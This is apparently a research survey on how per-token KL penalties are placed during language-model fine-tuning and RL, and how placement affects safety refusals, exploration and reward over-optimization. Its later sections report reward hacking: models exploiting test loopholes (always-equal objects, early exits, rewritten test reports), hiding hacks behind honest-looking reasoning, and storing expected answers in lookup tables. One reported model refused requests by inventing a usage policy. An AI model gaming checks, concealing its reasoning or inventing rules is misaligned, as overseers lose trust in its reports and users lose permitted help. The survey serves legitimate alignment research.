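Wang and colleagues also tested their word list by changing the probabilities of 50 selected tokens while Qwen2.5-7B generated responses to harmful prompts. Multiplying the odds of these tokens relative to the others by about 148 cut the rate of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could usually avoid harm without them. Boosting 50 random tokens had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most tokens are so rare that they would seldom appear even after the boost.

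In fine-tuning experiments on four model families, with up to 10% harmful data, PACT kept the rate of harmful responses between 5.75% and 9.27% on the StrongReject benchmark and between 13.5% and 29.5% on HarmBench. Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Relaxing the penalty where the model is uncertain

When the goal is to learn something new, a strict penalty at the important tokens can get in the way. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, relax it wherever the reference model is uncertain:

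$$\beta_t=\alpha\left(1-\frac{H_t}{H_{\max}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy. The expression in parentheses measures the reference model's certainty, and it equals 1 when the model gives one token all the probability. The exponent $\kappa$ controls how quickly the penalty falls as uncertainty rises.

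Researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, with 85 million parameters, to add numbers of up to seven digits while writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Most failures came from a few critical tokens, where the model had to copy the extra digit but often closed the list of digits too early, a mistake from which it never recovered.

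The reference model's certainty at the critical tokens was 0.13 lower than its average at the others. With $\kappa=150$, a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of the full penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.87 keeps less than a billionth, so the penalty barely constrains the model at the critical tokens.

With this penalty, the model learned to copy the extra digit and kept doing so, whereas with the standard penalty the probability of the right choice often fell back to its starting value. In a separate comparison with nine random seeds, however, accuracy improved only slightly, with wide error margins. Exponents from 10 to 500 helped, but training nearly failed at 10,000, where even a token with a certainty of 0.999 receives only 0.005% of the penalty.

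Vassoyan and colleagues didn't compare their rule with a weaker uniform penalty, which might also have given the model enough freedom at the critical tokens. They also acknowledge that the rule can't help where the reference model is confidently wrong, because the penalty stays at full strength there.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to larger models that solve mathematics and coding problems. They argue that uncertain tokens often link steps of reasoning, while predictable ones carry facts or finish words. Their method, Archer, ranks the tokens within each response by entropy:

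$$\beta_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{for the 20\% of tokens with the highest entropy}\\0.001&\text{for the rest}\end{cases}$$

Archer also loosens the clipping for uncertain tokens, letting their probability ratio range from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for other tokens. Across six mathematics benchmarks, its average accuracy was 59.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.5% for GRPO, and 74.6% with a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 68.8%. But the GRPO runs had no KL penalty and used different clipping.

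In ablations on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, both changes contributed to Archer's score of 29.4%. Removing the KL penalty but keeping the clipping lowered the score to 26.6%, not far above GRPO's 26.0%. Keeping the penalty but giving all tokens the same 20% clipping range lowered it to 27.7%.

Liu and colleagues write that a uniform KL penalty slows learning and reduces final performance, but their ablation tables don't include one. Without a comparison to a coefficient of 0.001 at every token, the results support a small penalty on predictable tokens but don't show that uncertain tokens need to be exempt.

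### The same idea with much larger coefficients

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, use a similar rule for a different reason. During reinforcement learning, a model often becomes so certain of its choices that it stops exploring, a problem called entropy collapse. Their method, SENT, has three coefficients:

$$\beta_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{for high-entropy tokens}\\0.5&\text{for most low-entropy tokens}\\2&\text{for low-entropy tokens with high covariance}\end{cases}$$

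A token has high covariance when its probability and advantage are both unusually high or both unusually low. Rewarding an already likely token makes the model more certain, so the strongest penalty applies to the tokens that reduce entropy fastest. SENT also trains on easier problems first, judging a problem's difficulty by how much the model's answers vary.

The ablation separates the KL rule from the order of the problems. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

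| Training | Average accuracy | At least one of 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 58.6% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 62.4% |
| GRPO, easier problems first | 42.1% | 64.9% |
| GRPO, penalty on low-entropy tokens | 42.3% | 67.0% |
| The same, with a stronger penalty at high covariance | 43.3% | 67.0% |
| Full SENT | 43.8% | 68.7% |

The KL rule clearly helped, but part of the gain came from avoiding the drop in accuracy that GRPO had caused. Presenting easier problems first, without the KL rule, gave almost the same average accuracy. As with Archer, the ablation has no run with an equally strong penalty on every token.

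SENT's KL coefficient of 0.5 is 500 times Archer's 0.001, although both methods worked on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Raising Archer's coefficient to 0.005 lowered its score to 26.2%. The two programs may compute the KL term differently, so a coefficient that works in one may not work in the other.

In Archer and SENT, the coefficient at a given position can change during training because it depends on the entropy of the model being trained. Vassoyan and colleagues use the entropy of the frozen reference model instead. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and training raises one of them to 99%. Under Vassoyan and colleagues' method, the penalty stays relaxed. Under SENT, the position now counts as low-entropy, so its coefficient rises from 0 to at least 0.5 and pulls the model back toward the reference model.

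At the optimum, keeping the better token at 99% with a coefficient of 0.5 would require its value to be 2.3 higher than the other token's. With a reward of 0 or 1, the gap can't exceed 1 unless GRPO's normalization enlarges it. Archer's coefficient would require a gap of only 0.0046. SENT can therefore partly undo a correct decision because the model has become confident in it. This is consistent with SENT's aim of preserving exploration but may reduce accuracy.

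### Keeping confident tokens and shortening the rest

Liu and colleagues consider uncertain tokens important, but Zeng, Hua and colleagues consider many of them wasted (*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, 2026). In one of their examples, a model wrote "Wait" early in a solution, with above-average confidence, and corrected a misreading. Much later, it wrote "Wait" with very low confidence, reopened a step it had already settled, and used another 700 tokens on it.

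Their method, TokenProbe, compares each token's log-probability with the average for the response, then selects the highest-scoring stretches of ten tokens as the core of the reasoning. The penalty coefficient is

$$\beta_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{outside the core, if the response is over its length limit}\\\beta&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Where a token's coefficient is 0, the loss also lowers that token's probability, and lowers it more the further the response exceeds the limit. Like Archer, TokenProbe relaxes the penalty mainly on uncertain tokens, but it does so to remove them.

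This version of TokenProbe cut the average response of Qwen3-8B from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. On the smallest model, it matched GRPO's 42.3% accuracy with less than half as many tokens. The tests limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which favors shorter answers because longer ones may be cut off before they reach a result.

The main ablation doesn't separate the effect of the relaxed KL penalty from that of the push against long responses. A second version of the method suggests that the uneven penalty isn't essential. It keeps the same penalty at every token and instead raises the advantage of core tokens and lowers that of the others in long responses. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 68.3% accuracy using 2,313 tokens.

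### Weights in preference training

In a DPO-style loss, the weight on a token's log-ratio acts as that token's penalty coefficient. By the telescoping identity, the loss optimizes the objective with those coefficients exactly if each weight depends only on the text before its token. Several methods do not meet this condition.

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (TDPO, 2024) keeps the same $\beta$ at every token but adds a KL divergence to the score of each response:

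$$s(y)=\beta\sum_t\Big[\delta_t+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The extra term makes the loss exact for a slightly different objective, which values each token by the reward the reference model would get by continuing from there. Call that value $V_t^{\mathrm{ref}}$. The optimal model for this objective satisfies

$$\beta\big[\delta_t+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]=V^{\mathrm{ref}}_{t+1}-V^{\mathrm{ref}}_t$$

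Adding this up over the response gives the final reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The same argument works with a coefficient $\beta_t$ that depends on the preceding text, as long as $\beta_t$ multiplies both the log-ratio and the KL. A second version of TDPO rescales the KL terms and blocks part of their gradient, so the match is no longer exact.

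The same KL term appears when Qi and colleagues derive their loss from a reinforcement-learning objective. They drop it because it is never negative, which leaves a lower bound on the original objective. Their coefficients satisfy the identity's condition because they depend only on position, but the loss uses only one response, so the normalizing terms cannot cancel between two responses.

*SparsePO* (2024) learns two weights for each token, one for the log-ratio and one for the KL divergence, and encourages many of them to be zero. The equation above holds only if the two weights are equal and depend on the preceding text alone. If they differ, the intermediate values don't cancel, and the loss no longer corresponds to a single penalty coefficient at each token.

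Learning the weights with the same loss as the language model also allows training to lower the loss without changing the model. Suppose a chosen response has two tokens with log-ratios of 1 and −1, and every log-ratio in the rejected response is 0. With both weights equal to 1, the two responses have the same score and the DPO loss is 0.69. Changing the weights to 1.5 and 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.31. Fixing the average weight at 1 doesn't prevent this, because training can still shift weight to the tokens that already favor the chosen response.

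If the weights depend on the model being trained but receive no gradient, the objective still changes during training. If the weights eventually stop changing and depend only on the preceding text, a model that minimizes the loss is optimal for those final weights. *Se-DPO* doesn't meet the second condition, because its weights also depend on the log-ratio of the chosen token.

The attention-weighted method of Huang and colleagues uses a coefficient of

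$$\beta_t=\beta\,n\,a_t$$

where $n$ is the length of the response and $a_t$ is the token's share of the attention when the starting model judges the pair, averaged over both orders of the responses. The judging model is frozen, so the weights don't change during training, but they do depend on the sampled tokens.

A weight that depends on the sampled token can even turn the penalty into a bonus. Suppose the reference model picks A or B half the time and the fine-tuned model picks A 90% of the time. If the log-ratio has a weight of 0.5 for A and 2 for B, its average is

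$$0.9\times0.5\ln1.8+0.1\times2\ln0.2\approx-0.06$$

A negative penalty would reward the model for diverging from the reference model. An ordinary KL divergence can't be negative, and multiplying it by a positive coefficient that is fixed before the token is drawn can't make it negative.

The attention weights are also very different from Qi and colleagues' schedule at the start of a response. In one Llama model, the first token received 12.6% of the attention. Models often attend heavily to the first token regardless of its meaning, and Huang and colleagues judged the openings in their data mostly unimportant, so they reset the first token's weight to the average. The most heavily weighted tokens were mainly short verdicts such as "True", "No" and "Neutral".

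Their method beat SimPO, a preference method that doesn't use a reference model, by up to 4% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. The two methods differ in more than their token weights, so this comparison alone can't show how much the weights contributed.

### When to loosen and when to tighten

The table summarizes where each method applies its strongest penalty.

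| Method | What determines the penalty | Training signal | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Position | Example responses | Second to fifth tokens |
| PACT | Vocabulary | Example responses | Words that safety training favored |
| Vassoyan and colleagues | Certainty of the frozen model | Checkable reward | Predictable tokens |
| Archer | Entropy of the current model | Checkable reward | Predictable tokens |
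| SENT | Entropy, probability and advantage | Checkable reward | Low-entropy tokens with high covariance |
| TokenProbe | Confidence and response length | Checkable reward | Confident stretches |
| Attention-weighted DPO | Attention while judging | Preferences | Tokens that influence the verdict |
| *Se-DPO* | Estimated reward and uncertainty | Preferences | Tokens with large estimated rewards |

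The disagreement may arise because loosening the penalty at important tokens helps when the reward is checkable and the model needs to explore, while tightening it there helps when the model could exploit a learned reward or must keep existing behavior. The addition experiment and Archer fit the first case. Qi and colleagues' loss and PACT fit the second because they protect refusals, and Huang and colleagues' method fits it because it trains on preferences from GPT-4 or a learned reward model.

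Other methods fit this pattern less well. SENT and TokenProbe both have checkable rewards, but SENT applies its strongest penalty where confidence and advantage are both high, and TokenProbe always keeps the penalty on the tokens it identifies as most important. Se-DPO learns from preferences and tightens the penalty on important tokens, but only because its loss works against its stated aim.

The disagreement is also partly about what makes a token important. A token the model is uncertain about may decide the answer, or it may be a needless "Wait". The opening of a refusal is important for safety even when the model is almost certain of it. Two methods can therefore both be described as protecting or freeing the important tokens while changing the same token's penalty in opposite directions.

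A uniform coefficient already lets the model diverge most at important tokens, so even a perfectly accurate reward doesn't by itself justify loosening the penalty there. Exempting those tokens may still have helped exploration in the addition task, where the standard penalty kept pulling the model back before it had reliably learned the right choice. Liu and colleagues instead justify an exemption as a way to preserve facts that the reward doesn't fully test.

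The case for tightening the penalty is strongest in Qi and colleagues' attacks. When the training examples begin with harmful answers, the training signal at the opening tokens is wrong, and diverging from the reference model there doesn't improve the model's true quality. For weak tilts, the best KL coefficient grows with the ratio of errors in the signal to real differences in quality, so it should be as high as possible at those tokens.

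For attention-weighted DPO, the same calculation supports a strict penalty on the most heavily weighted tokens only if the preference labels are less reliable for those tokens. But a one-word answer such as "True" or "No" may be among the easiest things for a judge to check, and the penalty would then be strictest where the labels are most reliable.

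## What placement does to over-optimization in language models

Most experiments on reward hacking in language models relate it to the total KL divergence from the reference model, without recording which tokens the divergence came from.

### What the total divergence predicts

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the gold score, as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

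Let $d$ be the square root of the total KL. Under PPO, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gold score rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls, even as the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the curve was $d\,(a-bd)$.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its coefficient, the gold score still depended only on the KL the model had reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. At a given KL, the penalized models had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

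The evidence does not justify concluding that only the total KL matters. PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses produces a KL divergence of only about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). A small, well-targeted change can also alter a model's behavior a lot. The PPO runs with different coefficients may all have spread their divergence over tokens in similar ways, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether placement matters.

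A rising KL isn't by itself a sign of hacking. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B with $\beta=0$ in which the KL rose along with a checkable reward, and describes this as healthy.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for response length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

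Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, so the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of $M$. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, adds about 6.2 nats to the useful budget.

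With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the predicted dependence on $M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two forms. Aouad and colleagues selected among or reweighted 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model instead of training a model with reinforcement learning. This caps the KL at about 9 nats and leaves out responses the reference model almost never writes.

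A gold score can itself be hacked. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When they trained language models against small judges that scored responses without reasoning first, proxy scores rose and gold scores fell, as usual. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve results, so the main runs had none. Models trained against small judges that did reason got very high gold scores, but one of these models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and praise its own refusal. Any comparison of penalty placements that relied on this gold judge would have treated those high scores as success.

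### Rare outputs with enormous scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argue that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

Suppose the proxy's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for every $t$ above 1, and is unrelated to true quality. Suppose also that fine-tuning raises the probability of errors above some threshold $t$ to $10/t$, without changing the relative probabilities of outputs on either side of it. The outputs above the threshold have an average error of $1.5t$, so they add about 15 to the average proxy reward whatever the threshold. The last column shows the most that normally distributed errors with the same variance could add at the same KL.

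| Threshold $t$ | Frequency in reference model | Frequency after fine-tuning | KL | Gain in proxy reward | Maximum gain with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 1 in $10^9$ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.48 |
| $10^5$ | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.06 |
| $10^7$ | 1 in $10^{21}$ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.007 |

True reward doesn't change in any row. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would raise the gain to 1,500, and a high enough threshold would make the KL tiny again. So the proxy reward has no upper limit at any KL above zero. Under the standard objective, the tilted distribution doesn't exist, because the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

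Moving the penalty between tokens can't fix this. The coefficient would have to exceed 400,000 for the penalty to outweigh the reward in the last row, and even that would fail with a higher threshold. Limiting the reward works, so a checkable reward of 0 or 1 rules out this extreme failure, though not ordinary hacking.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the optimal model's true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. They also don't claim that training would find the low-KL policies in the example, since a real run may increase both reward and KL instead.

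The reward models tested looked light-tailed. Scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normal on 16,000 texts that began with a few random tokens and were continued by Llama 7B-chat. A direct search also looked for token sequences with high scores. Producing the best sequence found 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the over-optimization seen so far, though future rewards could have them.

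### What an average per token hides

The numerical example also shows a weakness in per-token monitoring that exists even when rewards are finite. If a single token triggers the high score in the row with a KL of 0.0024, the average divergence at that position is 0.0024, the same as for a token whose probability has drifted harmlessly from 50% to 53.5%. But the triggering token's log-ratio is 25 in the affected responses, and a developer who inspected 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of seeing no affected ones.

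Monitoring the largest log-ratio at any token would help here, but it could miss a longer exploit. Suppose both models start a certain passage once in 10,000 responses. The reference model gives each of its next 73 tokens a probability of 71%, while the fine-tuned model gives each a probability of almost 100%. The whole passage is again about $10^{11}$ times as likely as before, but no token has a log-ratio above 0.35, so the change shows up only when the log-ratios are summed over the response.

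Some programs also clip extreme log-ratios to keep training stable. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping the log-ratio of a whole response introduces an error that more samples can't remove. With a limit of 10, the log-ratio of 25 in the example would count as 10, and making the response more likely would not raise the clipped value. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty on the rare outputs where the reward model has had the least training.

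### A penalty that reacts to rare deviations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.00003 down the rows of the table, but chi-squared rises from $10^5$ to $10^9$.

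Their argument assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $\rho$ on the reference model's outputs. Writing $\Delta$ for the gain over the reference model and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each reward under that model, they prove

$$\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{true}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

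If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, it is positive only when chi-squared is below 2.8, which implies a KL below about 1.3 nats. The guarantee therefore covers only fairly small changes. Tang and colleagues prove the related bound that the reward model's average error on the new model's outputs is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times its root-mean-square error on its own training distribution.

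The language-model experiment used a larger reward model to provide the true reward. The results are medians over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. The difference of 0.13 between them is half the standard deviation across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared gives better language models, although the chi-squared results varied less. Laidlaw and colleagues found larger benefits in simulated tasks such as traffic control and glucose monitoring, but mostly from penalizing changes in the situations the model reaches rather than in its individual actions. For a chatbot's single response, penalizing situations is equivalent to penalizing actions.

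Chi-squared also isn't the sum of per-token values, because the ratio for a response is a product over its tokens and small deviations compound. If 500 independent tokens each have a chi-squared of 0.01, the values sum to 5, but the chi-squared for the whole response is about 144. The total KL is only about 2.5. A developer who added up token-level chi-squared penalties would be solving a different problem from the one in the proof.

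### Hacking that survives the penalty

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found that a KL penalty could leave reward hacking in place and make it harder to notice. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion on competitive programming problems. Each model wrote its reasoning before its code.

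The researchers chose very hard problems and left three loopholes in the tests. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report. In the main setting, the researchers described these hacks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

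All four models learned to hack under most of the penalty coefficients tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02). In a wider sweep on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, lower coefficients led to faster hacking, so the penalty slowed hacking more than it prevented it.

The smaller Olmo hacked at similar rates in two runs with KL coefficients of 0 and 0.02. But the penalized model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack, even though it was prompted to keep its reasoning faithful to its output. With only two runs, Golechha and colleagues didn't claim that the penalty caused this difference.

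UK AISI's follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026), tested this. A language model judged whether the reasoning matched the code, and a response counted as unfaithful if it hacked without reasoning about the hack, or reasoned about a hack without hacking. Three pairs of runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo differed only in the penalty, and the reasoning was consistently less faithful with it. In a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5-32B, the unfaithful share rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it.

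Applying the KL penalty during training only to the code, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Keeping the full penalty but subtracting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning made almost all of the reasoning faithful. The models that hacked openly gave misaligned answers about three times as often on other tests. Part of that gap could exist because the tests miss bad intentions that a model doesn't write down.

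UK AISI's preferred explanation is that the penalty makes models less likely to write the words that describe a hack, because the reference model would rarely write them. The KL term was only 2% to 3% of the total loss, but the hacks needed no written reasoning, so leaving out the descriptions didn't reduce the reward. The researchers also considered whether the models had memorized the three hacks, but that can't be the whole explanation because Olmo also learned them without the penalty and still described them. Qwen's high rate without a penalty suggests that a model's earlier training matters too.

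### Why the reasoning can look normal while the answer changes

A small example shows how this could happen, and why the answer may depend on how the program computes the penalty. Suppose only hacks pass the tests, and the reference model plans a hack in 1% of its reasoning. It hacks 90% of the time after such a plan and 1% of the time after an honest one.

The tilted distribution keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions. Among the reference model's responses, 0.90% are hacks with a plan (honest reasoning about the hack) and 0.99% are hacks without one. At the exact optimum, 48% of hacks would therefore come with a plan, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports the same general effect in a small testbed, where a KL penalty pulled the model back to the base model's mix of hacks and real solutions. Training without the penalty had reached a better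 mix, so adding the penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

UK AISI put the KL penalty in the loss, where the gradient for a reasoning token leaves out the divergence that token causes later. Once the model hacks whether or not its reasoning plans to, both kinds of reasoning earn the same reward, and only the penalty still shapes the reasoning, by pulling it towards the reference model. The model would then plan a hack in just 1% of its reasoning but hack nearly every time, and its reasoning would look normal because it no longer affected the answer.

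This account makes predictions that researchers could test:

- Moving the penalty from the loss to the reward should make the reasoning more faithful. If the penalty covered only the code, planning the hack would become the cheaper route, because the reference model itself usually hacks after such a plan.
- A penalty on the reasoning alone should cause about as much unfaithfulness as a penalty on everything. UK AISI's follow-up covers no penalty, a full penalty and a code-only penalty, but not this case.
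- Replacing the model's honest-looking reasoning with a plan to hack, or deleting it, should leave the code almost unchanged.

UK AISI measured the KL divergence separately on reasoning and code. The unfaithful model's reasoning diverged much less from the reference model than the reasoning of the model rewarded for faithfulness. This fits the explanation but only weakly supports it, since reasoning that reads like an ordinary attempt will be close to the reference model whatever the cause.

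The example doesn't explain why half the unfaithfulness remained when the penalty covered only the code. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* offers a possible reason. In that paper, training a model to produce safe-looking outputs also made its reasoning look safe, partly because habits learned on outputs carried over to its reasoning. A penalty on the code might affect the reasoning in the same way, but the paper studies monitors that judge outputs, not KL penalties.

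### Comparing placements at equal divergence

UK AISI's code-only run is the most direct test of placement on a model that hacks its reward. It used the same $\beta$ as the full-penalty run but did not match its total KL, so the reasoning may have become more faithful partly because the model was less constrained overall.

Other experiments each cover part of the comparison. Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at equal KL but varied only a uniform coefficient. Tang and Munos compared two ways of computing the token penalty at equal divergence and found little difference, but they measured the reward used in training. Qi and colleagues showed that a strong constraint on the first few tokens protects refusals better than a uniform one, but they did not match the KL.

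The equal-KL test outlined for image models would also work for text. One model would have most of the penalty on the opening tokens, and the other would have most of it on the remaining tokens. Repeating the test at several values of total KL would give two curves of true reward against KL. If the curves matched, placement would make no difference for that task.

A study of KL placement could use hidden tests as the true reward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed visible tests. The visible pass rate approached 100% while the hidden one stalled at about 32%, because the models learned to store the expected answers in a lookup table. Several changes to training made the models mention this trick in their reasoning, but none stopped them from using it. A placement study should therefore measure hacking separately from the faithfulness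 of the model's reasoning.

### Hacked rewards and lost abilities

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse without reward hacking. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, instruction training hurt mathematical ability, but the models weren't exploiting an error in the instruction-following reward.

Reward hacking and lost abilities call for different measurements. A lookup table that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is hacking, because the same response gets a high proxy reward and a low true reward. If both rewards fall, or if the model gets worse only at tasks outside its training, it has probably lost an ability. Training programs normally compute the KL on the training prompts, so a low total KL on programming problems doesn't show that the model has kept its skills elsewhere.
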